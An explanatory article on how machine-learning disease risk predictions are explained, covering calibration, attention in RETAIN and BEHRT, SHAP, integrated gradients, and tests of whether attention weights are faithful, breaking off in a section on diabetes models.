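# Explaining machine-learning disease predictions: attention, LIME and SHAP, distillation and interpretable models

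## What is a clinical risk prediction, and what would count as explaining it?

A clinical risk prediction is the probability that a particular patient has a disease now, or will have some health outcome within a stated time. Doctors have used such estimates for decades, mostly from short scores and regression formulas, and machine learning has added models that use far more data. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. A logistic regression estimates the risk that a patient will need a permanent stoma after surgery for an obstructing colon cancer. A deep neural network estimates, from an electrocardiogram recorded while the heart beats normally, whether the patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can come and go. Both models take data about a patient and produce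 a number between 0 and 1.

A doctor could redo the regression with a pocket calculator, but nobody could do that with the network, so a doctor who doubts its answer has nothing to check. Explanation methods are meant to provide something to check, though they are based on quite different ideas of what an explanation is.

### From a health record to a probability

Most of the data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the information that a hospital or practice keeps about a patient's care. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) divides EHR data into structured data, such as diagnoses and procedures, and unstructured data, such as doctors' notes and medical images. Both kinds must be converted into numbers before a model can use them.

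In *Interpretable Disease Prediction based on Reinforcement Path Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied the usual steps to the records of 27,217 heart patients at a Chinese hospital. They wanted to predict from one hospital stay which of 53 circulatory diseases a patient would have at the next, so they excluded patients with only one admission. They turned each remaining stay into a row of numbers, with a 1 or a 0 for each known disease or risk factor and values for measurements such as laboratory tests and vital signs. They discarded any item missing from more than 30% of stays and filled the other gaps with statistical estimates. This left 30,918 stays from 9,927 patients.

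Training then uses pairs of a row and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the disease appeared and 0 if it did not. The algorithm computes a probability *p* for each row, compares it with *y*, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total error. The usual error for a yes-or-no outcome is the log loss, −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is close to zero when *p* is close to *y* and very large when a confident prediction is wrong. This procedure makes no reference to physiology, so the model picks up whatever regularities lower the error, including some that come from the way a hospital works. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease.

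This example uses an invented model small enough to show in full. It takes three yes-or-no findings (age over 75, atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure) and estimates a patient's risk of developing heart failure within a year. The three findings make eight types of patient, all equally common. The risks are made up for illustration.

| Over 75 | Atrial fibrillation | High blood pressure | One-year risk of heart failure |
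|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2% |
| no | no | yes | 4% |
| yes | no | no | 6% |
| no | yes | no | 8% |
| yes | no | yes | 9% |
| no | yes | yes | 11% |
| yes | yes | no | 20% |
| yes | yes | yes | 26% |

The average risk is 10.75%. The patient whose prediction needs explaining has all three findings, and so a risk of 26%.

### Ranking patients and getting the number right

It is worth checking whether a model predicts well before explaining its predictions. A model can predict well in one of two senses and poorly in the other. One sense is ranking patients by risk, which is measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

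Suppose 100 patients of each type in the table are followed for a year, and each type develops heart failure exactly as often as the model predicts. Then 86 patients develop it and 714 do not, which makes 61,404 pairs of one patient who develops it and one who does not. The model gives the patient who develops it the higher risk in about 71% of these pairs, counting ties as half, so its AUC is 0.71. Although every predicted risk is correct, the AUC is well below 1 because the three findings cannot fully separate the two groups. Most patients with all three stay well, and some with none develop heart failure.

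The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then seem to need no advanced surgery.

This kind of error shows up in a model's calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, that ranked 2 million patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold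 of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. A model trained where a disease is common may also overestimate the risk where the disease is rare. Yet machine-learning studies in medicine leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

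Explaining a predicted risk does not correct poor calibration. An explanation of why NICE Framingham gives a man a 22% risk could be right in every detail even if 22% is too high.

### Why a person can read some models and not others

Logistic regression adds up effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). With three findings the formula is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃,

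where each *x* is 1 if the patient has the finding and 0 if not. The coefficient *b* of a finding is what it adds to the log-odds, and e raised to the power *b* is the factor by which it multiplies the odds.

We can choose a logistic regression that agrees with the table for the patient with no findings and the three patients with a single finding. It starts at −3.89 and adds 1.14 for age over 75, 1.45 for atrial fibrillation and 0.71 for high blood pressure. Age therefore multiplies the odds by 3.1, fibrillation by 4.3 and blood pressure by 2.0 for every patient. The starting value and the three additions are the whole model, so anyone can add them up for the patient with all three findings and get −0.59, which is a risk of 36%.

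The table has 26%, so this regression does not match the invented model, and no other choice of four coefficients would match all eight rows either. Being over 75 adds 4 percentage points to the risk for a patient with neither of the other findings and 15 points for a patient with both. Effects that depend on each other in this way are called interactions, and they are one reason developers turn to more flexible models.

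A single decision tree can still express interactions readably, as a chain of questions that a reader follows from the top to a final risk. A boosted-tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Each tree is easy to read, but the effect of age is spread over dozens of them, at different cut-offs and below different earlier questions. In a neural network, each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a curved function, so one finding may affect the output through thousands of routes. Moss, Corsar and colleagues (2022) compare such networks with APACHE II, an intensive-care score that adds up points for 12 physiological variables, in *Demystifying the Black Box*. They write that an expert can say in general what a network's layers do, but cannot follow how thousands of parameters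 worked together to produce one prediction.

Such a model is a black box, meaning that a person cannot follow how it reaches its predictions, even with access to the code. The invented model would also be a black box to a doctor who saw only the 26%. Printing its table would let the doctor follow the prediction when there are three findings, but a table for thirty yes-or-no findings would have more than a billion rows.

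Size also affects how readable a simple model is. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, distinguish two meanings of "readable". A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and calculate its output, and decomposable if a person can examine each part on its own. A logistic regression with four numbers is both. One with several thousand diagnosis codes as inputs is not simulatable, which is why *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) disputes the common belief that linear models are always easier to interpret than deep networks.

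### What an explanation can be

An answer to "Why 26%?" is a local explanation, meaning it concerns a single patient's prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all patients. The two can differ and both be correct. In the invented model, being over 75 adds 9 points of risk, averaged over the possible combinations of the other two findings. This average is part of a global explanation, but a doctor who applied it to the patient with all three findings would underestimate the effect of age, which adds 15 points for that patient.

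Some explanations are built into the model. For example, a logistic regression computes the risk from its coefficients, which also serve as the explanation. Other explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training, for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. Some post hoc methods need access to the internals of a particular kind of model, such as the splits in its trees. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, so a hospital could apply one to a commercial product whose code the vendor keeps secret.

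In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a doctor reads that the patient's 26% risk is mainly due to high blood pressure. This is plausible, since high blood pressure is a well-known cause of heart failure. But it is unfaithful, because the model's prediction falls only to 20% without high blood pressure, compared with 11% without being over 75 and 9% without atrial fibrillation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In a clinic, a doctor who finds the explanation convincing has no reason to look further.

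Anyone who can see the full table can catch that error. Checking an explanation of a real black box is much harder, because nobody can observe the reasoning that the explanation should match. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem. Jin and colleagues go further, arguing that any simple explanation of a truly complex model is inherently unfaithful to it. Taken strictly, that would rule out most of the field. It seems more useful to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Three numbers, one per finding, cannot reproduce all eight rows of the table, but some sets of numbers come much closer than others.

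Even a faithful explanation describes associations in the data, not causes, as Padmanabhan and colleagues stress. The model predicts a risk 6 points lower for an otherwise identical patient without high blood pressure, but a drug that lowers blood pressure would not necessarily reduce the risk by 6 points. Moss and colleagues add that these methods indicate which data contributed most to a prediction but not why, so clinicians supply their own reason, perhaps from prior belief.

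How much any of this counts against a method depends on what the explanation is for. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, argue that the reason for wanting an explanation determines what needs explaining. A doctor treating a patient needs a local explanation, which covers that patient's prediction, while a committee deciding whether to approve the model for the whole hospital needs a global one, which covers the model's overall behavior. A developer looking for errors has little use for an explanation that is convincing but doesn't accurately describe the model.

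### Four families of methods

Attention is a mechanism within neural networks that computes a weight for each part of the input, such as each past visit. The network then predicts from the weighted sum, and a reader can look up which visits had large weights. Sun and colleagues cite a network of this kind that predicts the onset of heart failure. The network learns to assign the weights during training. *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* points out that LIME and SHAP instead alter the data after training and measure the effect.

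LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are the best-known model-agnostic explainers. Both give each input an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. LIME makes altered copies of the patient's data, runs them through the black box, and fits a small linear model to the predicted risks. SHAP divides the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average among the inputs. For the invented patient, that difference is 26 minus 10.75, or 15.25 points. Researchers have used SHAP to explain a model of kidney injury after heart surgery, and LIME to explain one that predicts macular degeneration, an eye disease.

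Distillation trains a simpler student model on the probabilities predicted by a complex teacher model, and people then interpret the student instead of the teacher. Sun and colleagues' examples include a set of weighted rules used to explain an opaque model of Alzheimer's disease, and boosted trees used to explain a neural network that predicts death. Boosted trees are an odd choice because *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* lists gradient boosting among the black boxes.

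The remaining family consists of intrinsically interpretable models, which don't need a second model to explain them. It includes points scores, short rule lists, small trees and additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input. The doctor reads the same model that computes the risk, so the explanation is faithful, though the model's accuracy may be in question.

Sun and colleagues' paper states this fourfold division and credits it to a review of EHR studies published between January 2009 and May 2019. That review, Payrovnaziri and colleagues' *Explainable artificial intelligence models using real-world electronic health record data* (2020), instead sorted 42 studies into five classes: knowledge distillation and rule extraction (13), intrinsically interpretable models (9), data dimensionality reduction (8), attention (7), and feature interaction and importance (5). The fourfold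 version leaves out dimensionality reduction, which condenses many inputs into fewer and does not by itself explain how a model arrived at a risk. It also replaces feature interaction and importance with the narrower heading of model-agnostic methods.

That last swap is only approximate. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, also count five post hoc, model-agnostic studies among the 42, but theirs include a surrogate model and a case of rule pruning, which sound more like distillation and rule extraction, so the two sets of five are probably not identical. The counts are also dated, because SHAP was introduced only in 2017 and has since come to dominate published studies. But Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health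 record in oncology*, still use all five classes for cancer models.

The families overlap, and surveys classify the same method differently. Padmanabhan and colleagues class attention weights as post hoc, while Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare*, count attention as built-in. Both choices are defensible, because the weights take part in the prediction but the network around them remains opaque. Distillation is model-agnostic in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) and model-specific in *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI*. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) puts LIME, and the version of SHAP that builds on it, under distillation. LIME does train a simple model to imitate a complex one, though only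 in the neighbourhood of a single patient, so, as with any distilled model, it may not match the original closely.

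## How does attention point to the parts of a record behind a prediction?

Attention came to risk prediction from machine translation. Early translation networks compressed each sentence into one list of numbers, which made it hard to translate well. With attention, a network keeps a separate list for each word and computes how much each list should count towards the next word of the translation. Health records pose a similar problem. The patients in *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) had 54 visits on average, and most of those visits probably had little to do with the disease the model was predicting.

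### Scores, weights and a weighted sum

Suppose a network has turned each of a patient's three visits into a list of numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃. A small part of the network computes a score *e* for each visit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

αⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) / [exp(*e*₁) + exp(*e*₂) + exp(*e*₃)].

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The network multiplies each visit's list by its weight and adds the results to get the context vector, *c* = α₁*h*₁ + α₂*h*₂ + α₃*h*₃, which it uses to predict the risk.

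Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to display as percentages. But a visit that lowers the predicted risk gets a positive weight just like one that raises it, and the weights still add up to 1 when none of the patient's visits are relevant.

An attention weight can also apply to information from more than one visit. Before 2016 the usual choice for sequences was a recurrent network, which reads the visits in order and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each one. Each hidden state depends on the current visit and the previous state, so the third state can carry information from the first visit. Suppose a patient was diagnosed with atrial fibrillation at the first visit and came to the third with a rash. If the third hidden state has a weight of 0.67, the network may have used the rash, or it may have used information about the fibrillation that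 the state still carries. A reader would naturally conclude that the rash drove the prediction, but cannot tell from the weight alone.

### How RETAIN keeps the codes separate

Choi and colleagues solved this by using recurrent networks only to compute the weights, and applying those weights to something much simpler than a hidden state. Their model makes a prediction in five steps.

1. **Embedding.** The codes recorded at visit *j* form a row *x*ⱼ of ones and zeros. Each code *k* has its own column of numbers, W_emb[:,k], and the visit's embedding *v*ⱼ is the sum of the columns for the codes that are present.
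2. **Visit weights.** A recurrent network reads the embeddings from the latest visit back to the earliest and produces a score for each. Softmax turns the scores into one weight αⱼ per visit.
3. **Variable weights.** Another recurrent network, also running backwards, produces a list βⱼ for each visit. It has one number between −1 and 1 for every coordinate of the embedding.
4. **Context vector.** The model computes *c* = Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ *v*ⱼ), where ⊙ means multiplying two lists coordinate by coordinate.
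5. **Output.** For a single disease, the log-odds are W*c* + *b*, and the logistic function turns them into a probability.

Choi and colleagues compare the backward order to how a doctor works, from the present to the past. It also lets the first visit's score change as later visits are added, whereas a network reading forwards would compute that score before reading any other visit and keep it the same at every later date.

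Steps 1, 4 and 5 involve only multiplication and addition, which makes it possible to trace the output back to individual codes. Putting step 4 into step 5 gives log-odds of *b* + W Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ *v*ⱼ). By step 1, *v*ⱼ is Σₖ *x*ⱼₖ W_emb[:,k], and moving the sums to the front gives

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) *x*ⱼₖ.

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of code *k* at visit *j*. The formula looks like a logistic regression with a coefficient for each code, except that the two recurrent networks recompute the coefficients for every patient and visit.

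For example, suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, W is 2, and the embedding of a code for an irregular heartbeat is 1.5. In the last visit, where α is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the code contributes 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the log-odds. In an earlier visit, where α is 0.2 and β is −0.5, it contributes −0.3. The code therefore multiplies the odds by 3.3 in the last visit and by 0.74 in the earlier one.

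Alpha alone does not determine the sign or size of these effects. If β in the last visit were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the code would add only 0.24 there. This is less than the 0.3 it subtracts in the earlier visit, even though the last visit has four times the attention weight.

The contributions add up exactly to the model's output, which is not true of most explanations of a neural network. But Choi and colleagues derived them with α and β held fixed, and in the model both depend on the record. Suppose the patient in the example has only those two visits, with only that code in each. The total contribution is 0.9, and the earlier visit's contribution of −0.3 suggests that deleting it would raise the log-odds by 0.3. But the last visit would then have an α of 1, because softmax weights must add up to 1, and its code would contribute 1.5. Its β would stay the same, since the backward network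 reads the last visit first. The log-odds would therefore rise by 0.6, twice as much as the contribution suggests. The formula describes how the model applied its weights to this record, but not why its two recurrent networks produced those weights.

Attention weights don't show whether an item raised or lowered a predicted risk, though they are easily read that way. In *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied softmax weights directly to 105 items of data, such as laboratory values and drugs, for 736 patients with heart failure. Another network then used the weighted items to predict whether each patient would be readmitted to hospital within a year. For one patient, a calcium channel blocker had a weight of 0.024, about two and a half times an equal share. Chen and colleagues call this consistent with a guideline that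 warns of harm from these drugs in some patients with heart failure. But the weight would be positive even if the drug had lowered the predicted risk, because the direction of the effect depends on the layers after the weighting.

### Predicting heart failure

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, an American health system. They selected 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 controls of similar age, sex and location who did not, and used the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis or the matching date. They compared these models, among others:

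| Model | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | counts of each code | 0.7900 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | counts of each code | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network with attention on hidden states | ordered visits | 0.8624 |
| Plain recurrent network | ordered visits | 0.8706 |
| RETAIN | ordered visits | 0.8705 |

Each AUC is uncertain by about 0.01, so RETAIN's readable structure did not detectably reduce accuracy compared with the plain recurrent network. RETAIN's lead over logistic regression is large, but not all of it comes from reading visits in order, because the small neural network closed nearly half the gap using the same counts as the regression. By design, about 12% of the patients were cases. This is far more than would be expected in a clinic, where the predicted risks would probably be too high without recalibration.

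Choi and colleagues chose one patient who developed heart failure to illustrate RETAIN's explanations. The early visits were for skin problems, including the removal of a lesion. Later visits recorded an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN estimated the patient's risk of heart failure at 24.7%. The recent heart codes contributed most to this estimate, and the skin codes contributed almost nothing.

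They then reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart problems came first and the skin problems last. The heart codes still raised the risk, but by less, and the prediction fell to 9.0%. This shows that the model uses the order of visits, whereas a logistic regression on code counts would give the same risk for both orders. The lower risk makes some medical sense, but no patient had the reversed history, so nobody can check whether 9.0% is right.

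In a last variation, Choi and colleagues added codes for two kinds of drug used to treat the irregular heartbeat, antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants. The drug codes made negative contributions, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. They took this to suggest that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk of heart failure.

A negative contribution from a prescription code does not show that the drug lowers the risk of heart failure, because contributions describe associations, not causes. Patients with a prescription may see a doctor more often or have a milder form of the condition the drug treats. Some patients without the code may take the drug anyway, if another provider prescribed it. Any of these could make the contribution negative even if the drug had no effect on heart failure.

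Such inferences can be unreliable. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, report that FlatASCEND, their model for simulating a patient's future record, reproduced the correct direction of only 4 out of 10 drug effects in hospital data. Claims about treatment need a comparison with people who actually received it. HealthFormer, a model trained on data from over 15,000 people, was tested this way. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) reports that the model's predictions of six-month changes in diastolic blood pressure had a correlation of 0.78 with the changes measured in a nutrition trial outside its training data. Even this test does not separate the effect of the diet from changes that would have happened without it.

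### From visits to links between diagnoses

Researchers now use RETAIN mainly as a baseline. Most newer models of health records are transformers, which have no recurrent network and rely on attention throughout. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for translation. *C2DLM* (2025), a paper on language models, gives the central formula as

softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*) V.

A transformer gives each diagnosis in a health record three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of diagnoses, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. It then divides by the square root of the lists' length *d*, which keeps the scores from growing with that length. Softmax turns each diagnosis's scores into weights, and the weighted sum of all the values becomes that diagnosis's new list of numbers. A record with 50 diagnoses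 therefore has a table of 2,500 weights, whereas RETAIN has a single α per visit. The transformer also computes several such tables side by side, in parts called heads, and repeats the process over several layers.

*BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to the records of 1.6 million British patients. The model treats diagnoses as words and visits as sentences. It first learned to fill in diagnoses that the researchers had hidden, and then to predict which of 301 conditions a patient would have at the next visit or within 6 or 12 months. For the next visit, its AUC was 0.954, compared with 0.921 for RETAIN. These figures are not comparable with RETAIN's 0.8705 for heart failure, because Li and colleagues calculated the AUC within each patient and then averaged across patients. An AUC calculated this way is the chance that the model ranks a condition the patient will have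 above one the patient will not have, so a model can do well partly by ranking common conditions above rare ones.

Li and colleagues displayed the attention weights from BEHRT's last layer for two patients to show that the model is interpretable. In one patient, rheumatoid arthritis had strong links to disorders of the tendons and joint linings that appeared much later in the record. They describe the links as non-directional, meaning that the two diagnoses are associated without one causing the other. They also note that the labels are a simplification, since each position represents a disease in context, at a particular age and visit.

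The display shows a doctor which diagnoses the network combined, but doctors usually want to understand a particular prediction. BEHRT computes all 301 disease probabilities from a single pass through the record, so its attention weights are the same for every disease. Those weights alone cannot explain why the risk of one disease is high and the risk of another is low. RETAIN's contribution formula avoids this problem because it includes the output weights W, which are specific to each disease.

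There are also far more weights than anyone can read. BEHRT has 6 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 180,000 weights for a record with 50 diagnoses. As with hidden states, information also gets mixed together. After the first layer, the list of numbers at the position for arthritis already contains information from the other diagnoses, so a large weight on that position in a later layer may not mean that arthritis itself was important.

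Sainsbury and colleagues measured something close to this in FlatASCEND, another transformer, using sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. At the input, 46% of the features responded to a single type of code. By layer 6 only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 types. One of those deeper features responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators. The details of individual features are not very reliable, since only 21% of the features reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoders from different random starting points. But the overall trend supports the general observation in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) that attention patterns become harder to interpret in deeper layers.

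Attention flow condenses the tables by following the weights through all the layers back to the input. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) describes it as less noisy than the raw weights. Another method multiplies each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the chosen output changes as the weight changes. This ties the weights to one prediction. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this method the most faithful of six on hospital records.

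### What recent disease forecasters use instead

Delphi-2M illustrates how the role of attention has changed. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, a modified version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, trained on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death from a person's past diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. When predicting the next diagnosis for participants it had not trained on, it had an average AUC of about 0.76 across these diseases. For predictions at least a year ahead, the average was 0.69 in the UK Biobank and 0.67 in Danish registry data.

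Delphi-2M uses attention in 12 layers of 12 heads each, but Shmatko and colleagues explain its predictions mainly with SHAP. They repeatedly replaced parts of a person's record with a "no event" placeholder, reran the model, and used the changes in its output to give each past event an attribution. An attribution measures how much an event raised or lowered the predicted rate of a particular outcome, which attention weights could not have provided. In one person, a series of digestive diseases raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold, and the cancer diagnosis that followed raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold.

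Their paper uses attention only as a supporting check. The SHAP values, averaged over the validation participants, show that a cancer diagnosis raised the predicted death rate for years, while the effect of septicaemia, a severe blood infection, soon faded. The attention maps in the supplement follow the same pattern, with cancer keeping its weight for a long time and septicaemia losing it quickly. A conventional survival analysis also agreed with the SHAP result, which is stronger support because that analysis uses the patients' outcomes directly, without the model.

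The explanations also exposed a flaw in the model, whose predictions depend partly on which sources a person's records came from. Only some participants had hospital records in the database, and 93% of septicaemia diagnoses came from hospitals. The model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data as for people with none. SHAP values also showed that diseases from the same type of source influenced each other more strongly. Some of the apparent effect of one disease on another may therefore come from how the UK Biobank collected its data. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the associations the model learned as causes that a doctor could act on.

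Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, also chose another method over attention. Their model, BERT-LER, learned from a database of 75 million patients and includes laboratory results as well as diagnoses and drugs. They criticise an earlier transformer, TransformEHR, because its attention scores identify important features without connecting them to patient outcomes. They use integrated gradients instead, which compares the record *x* with a blank baseline *x*′. The attribution of input *i* is

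(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*,

where F is the model's output. In words, the method moves gradually from the blank record to the real one, averages the gradient for each input along the way, and multiplies it by how far that input has moved. The attributions can be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference between the two outputs. If the output were simply the product of two inputs that both go from 0 to 1, each input would get 0.5.

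Du and colleagues preferred integrated gradients to SHAP mainly because it is faster. SHAP needs more runs of the model as records get longer, while the computation for integrated gradients depends on the number of steps between the blank record and the real one. They give the example of a hypothetical asthma patient whose predicted risk of losing control of the disease is 60%, and colour each code in the record as positive, negative or neutral. They also mention two extensions of BEHRT, ExBEHRT and M-BEHRT, that use gradients for their explanations instead of BEHRT's attention display.

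Like Choi and colleagues, other researchers have kept attention but changed what it applies to. *DT-BEHRT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a summary position for each group of diseases, such as those of the circulatory system. Each summary draws directly only on diagnoses in its own group, and a final attention step weights the summaries. A weight on "circulatory diseases" is easier to understand than one on an unnamed hidden state. However, the diagnoses still exchange information with the rest of the record in every layer, so after the first layer the circulatory summary can also contain information about a kidney disease or a drug.

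*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) avoids most of this mixing by making the input to attention very small. For each measurement, such as heart rate or lactate, the model stores the latest value, the time since that value and the slope between the last two readings, along with markers for missing data. It applies one round of attention to the values and one to the slopes, then adds both results to the latest value to forecast the next one. Each attention weight therefore belongs to a measurement that a doctor can name, and Joshi and Hauskrecht report that tests in which they erased attention support interpreting the weights this way. The design suits short-term forecasts, where recent readings contain most of the information. For predictions that need a longer history, they combine it with a larger model, whose contribution to the forecast is again hard to interpret.

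## Do attention weights show what the model used?

If a network predicts a high risk because it attended mostly to one word or visit, moving the attention elsewhere should change the prediction. The weights should also roughly agree with other measures of influence, such as how much deleting the word changes the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran both tests on language-processing networks, and the weights mostly failed. They often did not correlate with gradients, and very different weights could give the same prediction.

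### Swapping the weights on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on medical records. In three of the five tasks, networks used notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, or which of 25 conditions a patient had. In the other two, they used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery. The average length of a patient's notes ranged from about 2,600 to 3,900 words, depending on the task.

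The main network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with attention weights on the hidden state at each word. A much simpler network processed each word separately, with no information from the words around it. For each patient, the researchers ranked the words by attention weight and again by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

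A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The averages for the LSTM ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, so the two rankings put about 62% to 75% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The simple network's averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.89, or about 78% to 95% of pairs.

The gap between the networks makes sense, because the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words and the simple network's lists do not.

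The low correlations are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, though. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, and most words in a 3,900-word record have nothing to do with the outcome. Two measures could agree on the ten words that matter and still have a low τ because they order thousands of irrelevant words differently. Gradients are also an imperfect standard, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

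They then changed the weights directly, keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. First they shuffled each patient's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. In most cases the predictions stayed the same. For one intensive-care note, a very different set of weights changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

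Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a record has three words, and giving all the attention to the first, second or third would produce log-odds of 0, 1 or 2, respectively. Weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 give log-odds of 1, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. A display of the weights would highlight the middle word in the first case and the other two in the second. With thousands of words, far more combinations of weights give the same total.

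The last experiment took weights from another model. Jain and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to a "bag of words", which records the words in the notes but ignores their order. They applied softmax to the absolute size of each word's coefficient and put the results into the trained LSTM in place of its own weights. The AUCs were as follows:

| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | LSTM with substituted weights |
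|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The substituted weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, but the AUC fell by at most 0.05. It rose by 0.02 for knee surgery, but that test set had only 48 patients with complications, too few for such a small difference to be reliable. When the researchers trained the LSTM with the substituted weights from the start, it did about as well as with attention weights it learned itself.

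Attention raised the LSTM's AUC by between 0.08 and 0.13, but this only brought it level with the logistic regression, whose coefficients are easy to interpret. Those coefficients carry information about which words predict the outcome, so substituting them for the attention weights replaced one sensible set of weights with another. The substitution therefore doesn't show that arbitrary weights would work.

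### Ten models of diabetes

*Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* tested attention on simpler data, with no sequence of words or visits. The researchers used a national health survey of 33,065 Koreans to predict whether each person had been diagnosed with diabetes. Their networks applied softmax weights directly to about 127 variables, so each weight corresponded to a named variable. They included fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, to see whether attention would give it a high weight.

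They built four versions of a network with attention. Two had a single set of attention weights and two combined 20 sets. One version in each pair modelled uncertainty by drawing the weights from a normal distribution instead of computing fixed values. The four versions had AUCs from 0.948 to 0.976, compared with 0.977 for the same kind of network without attention.

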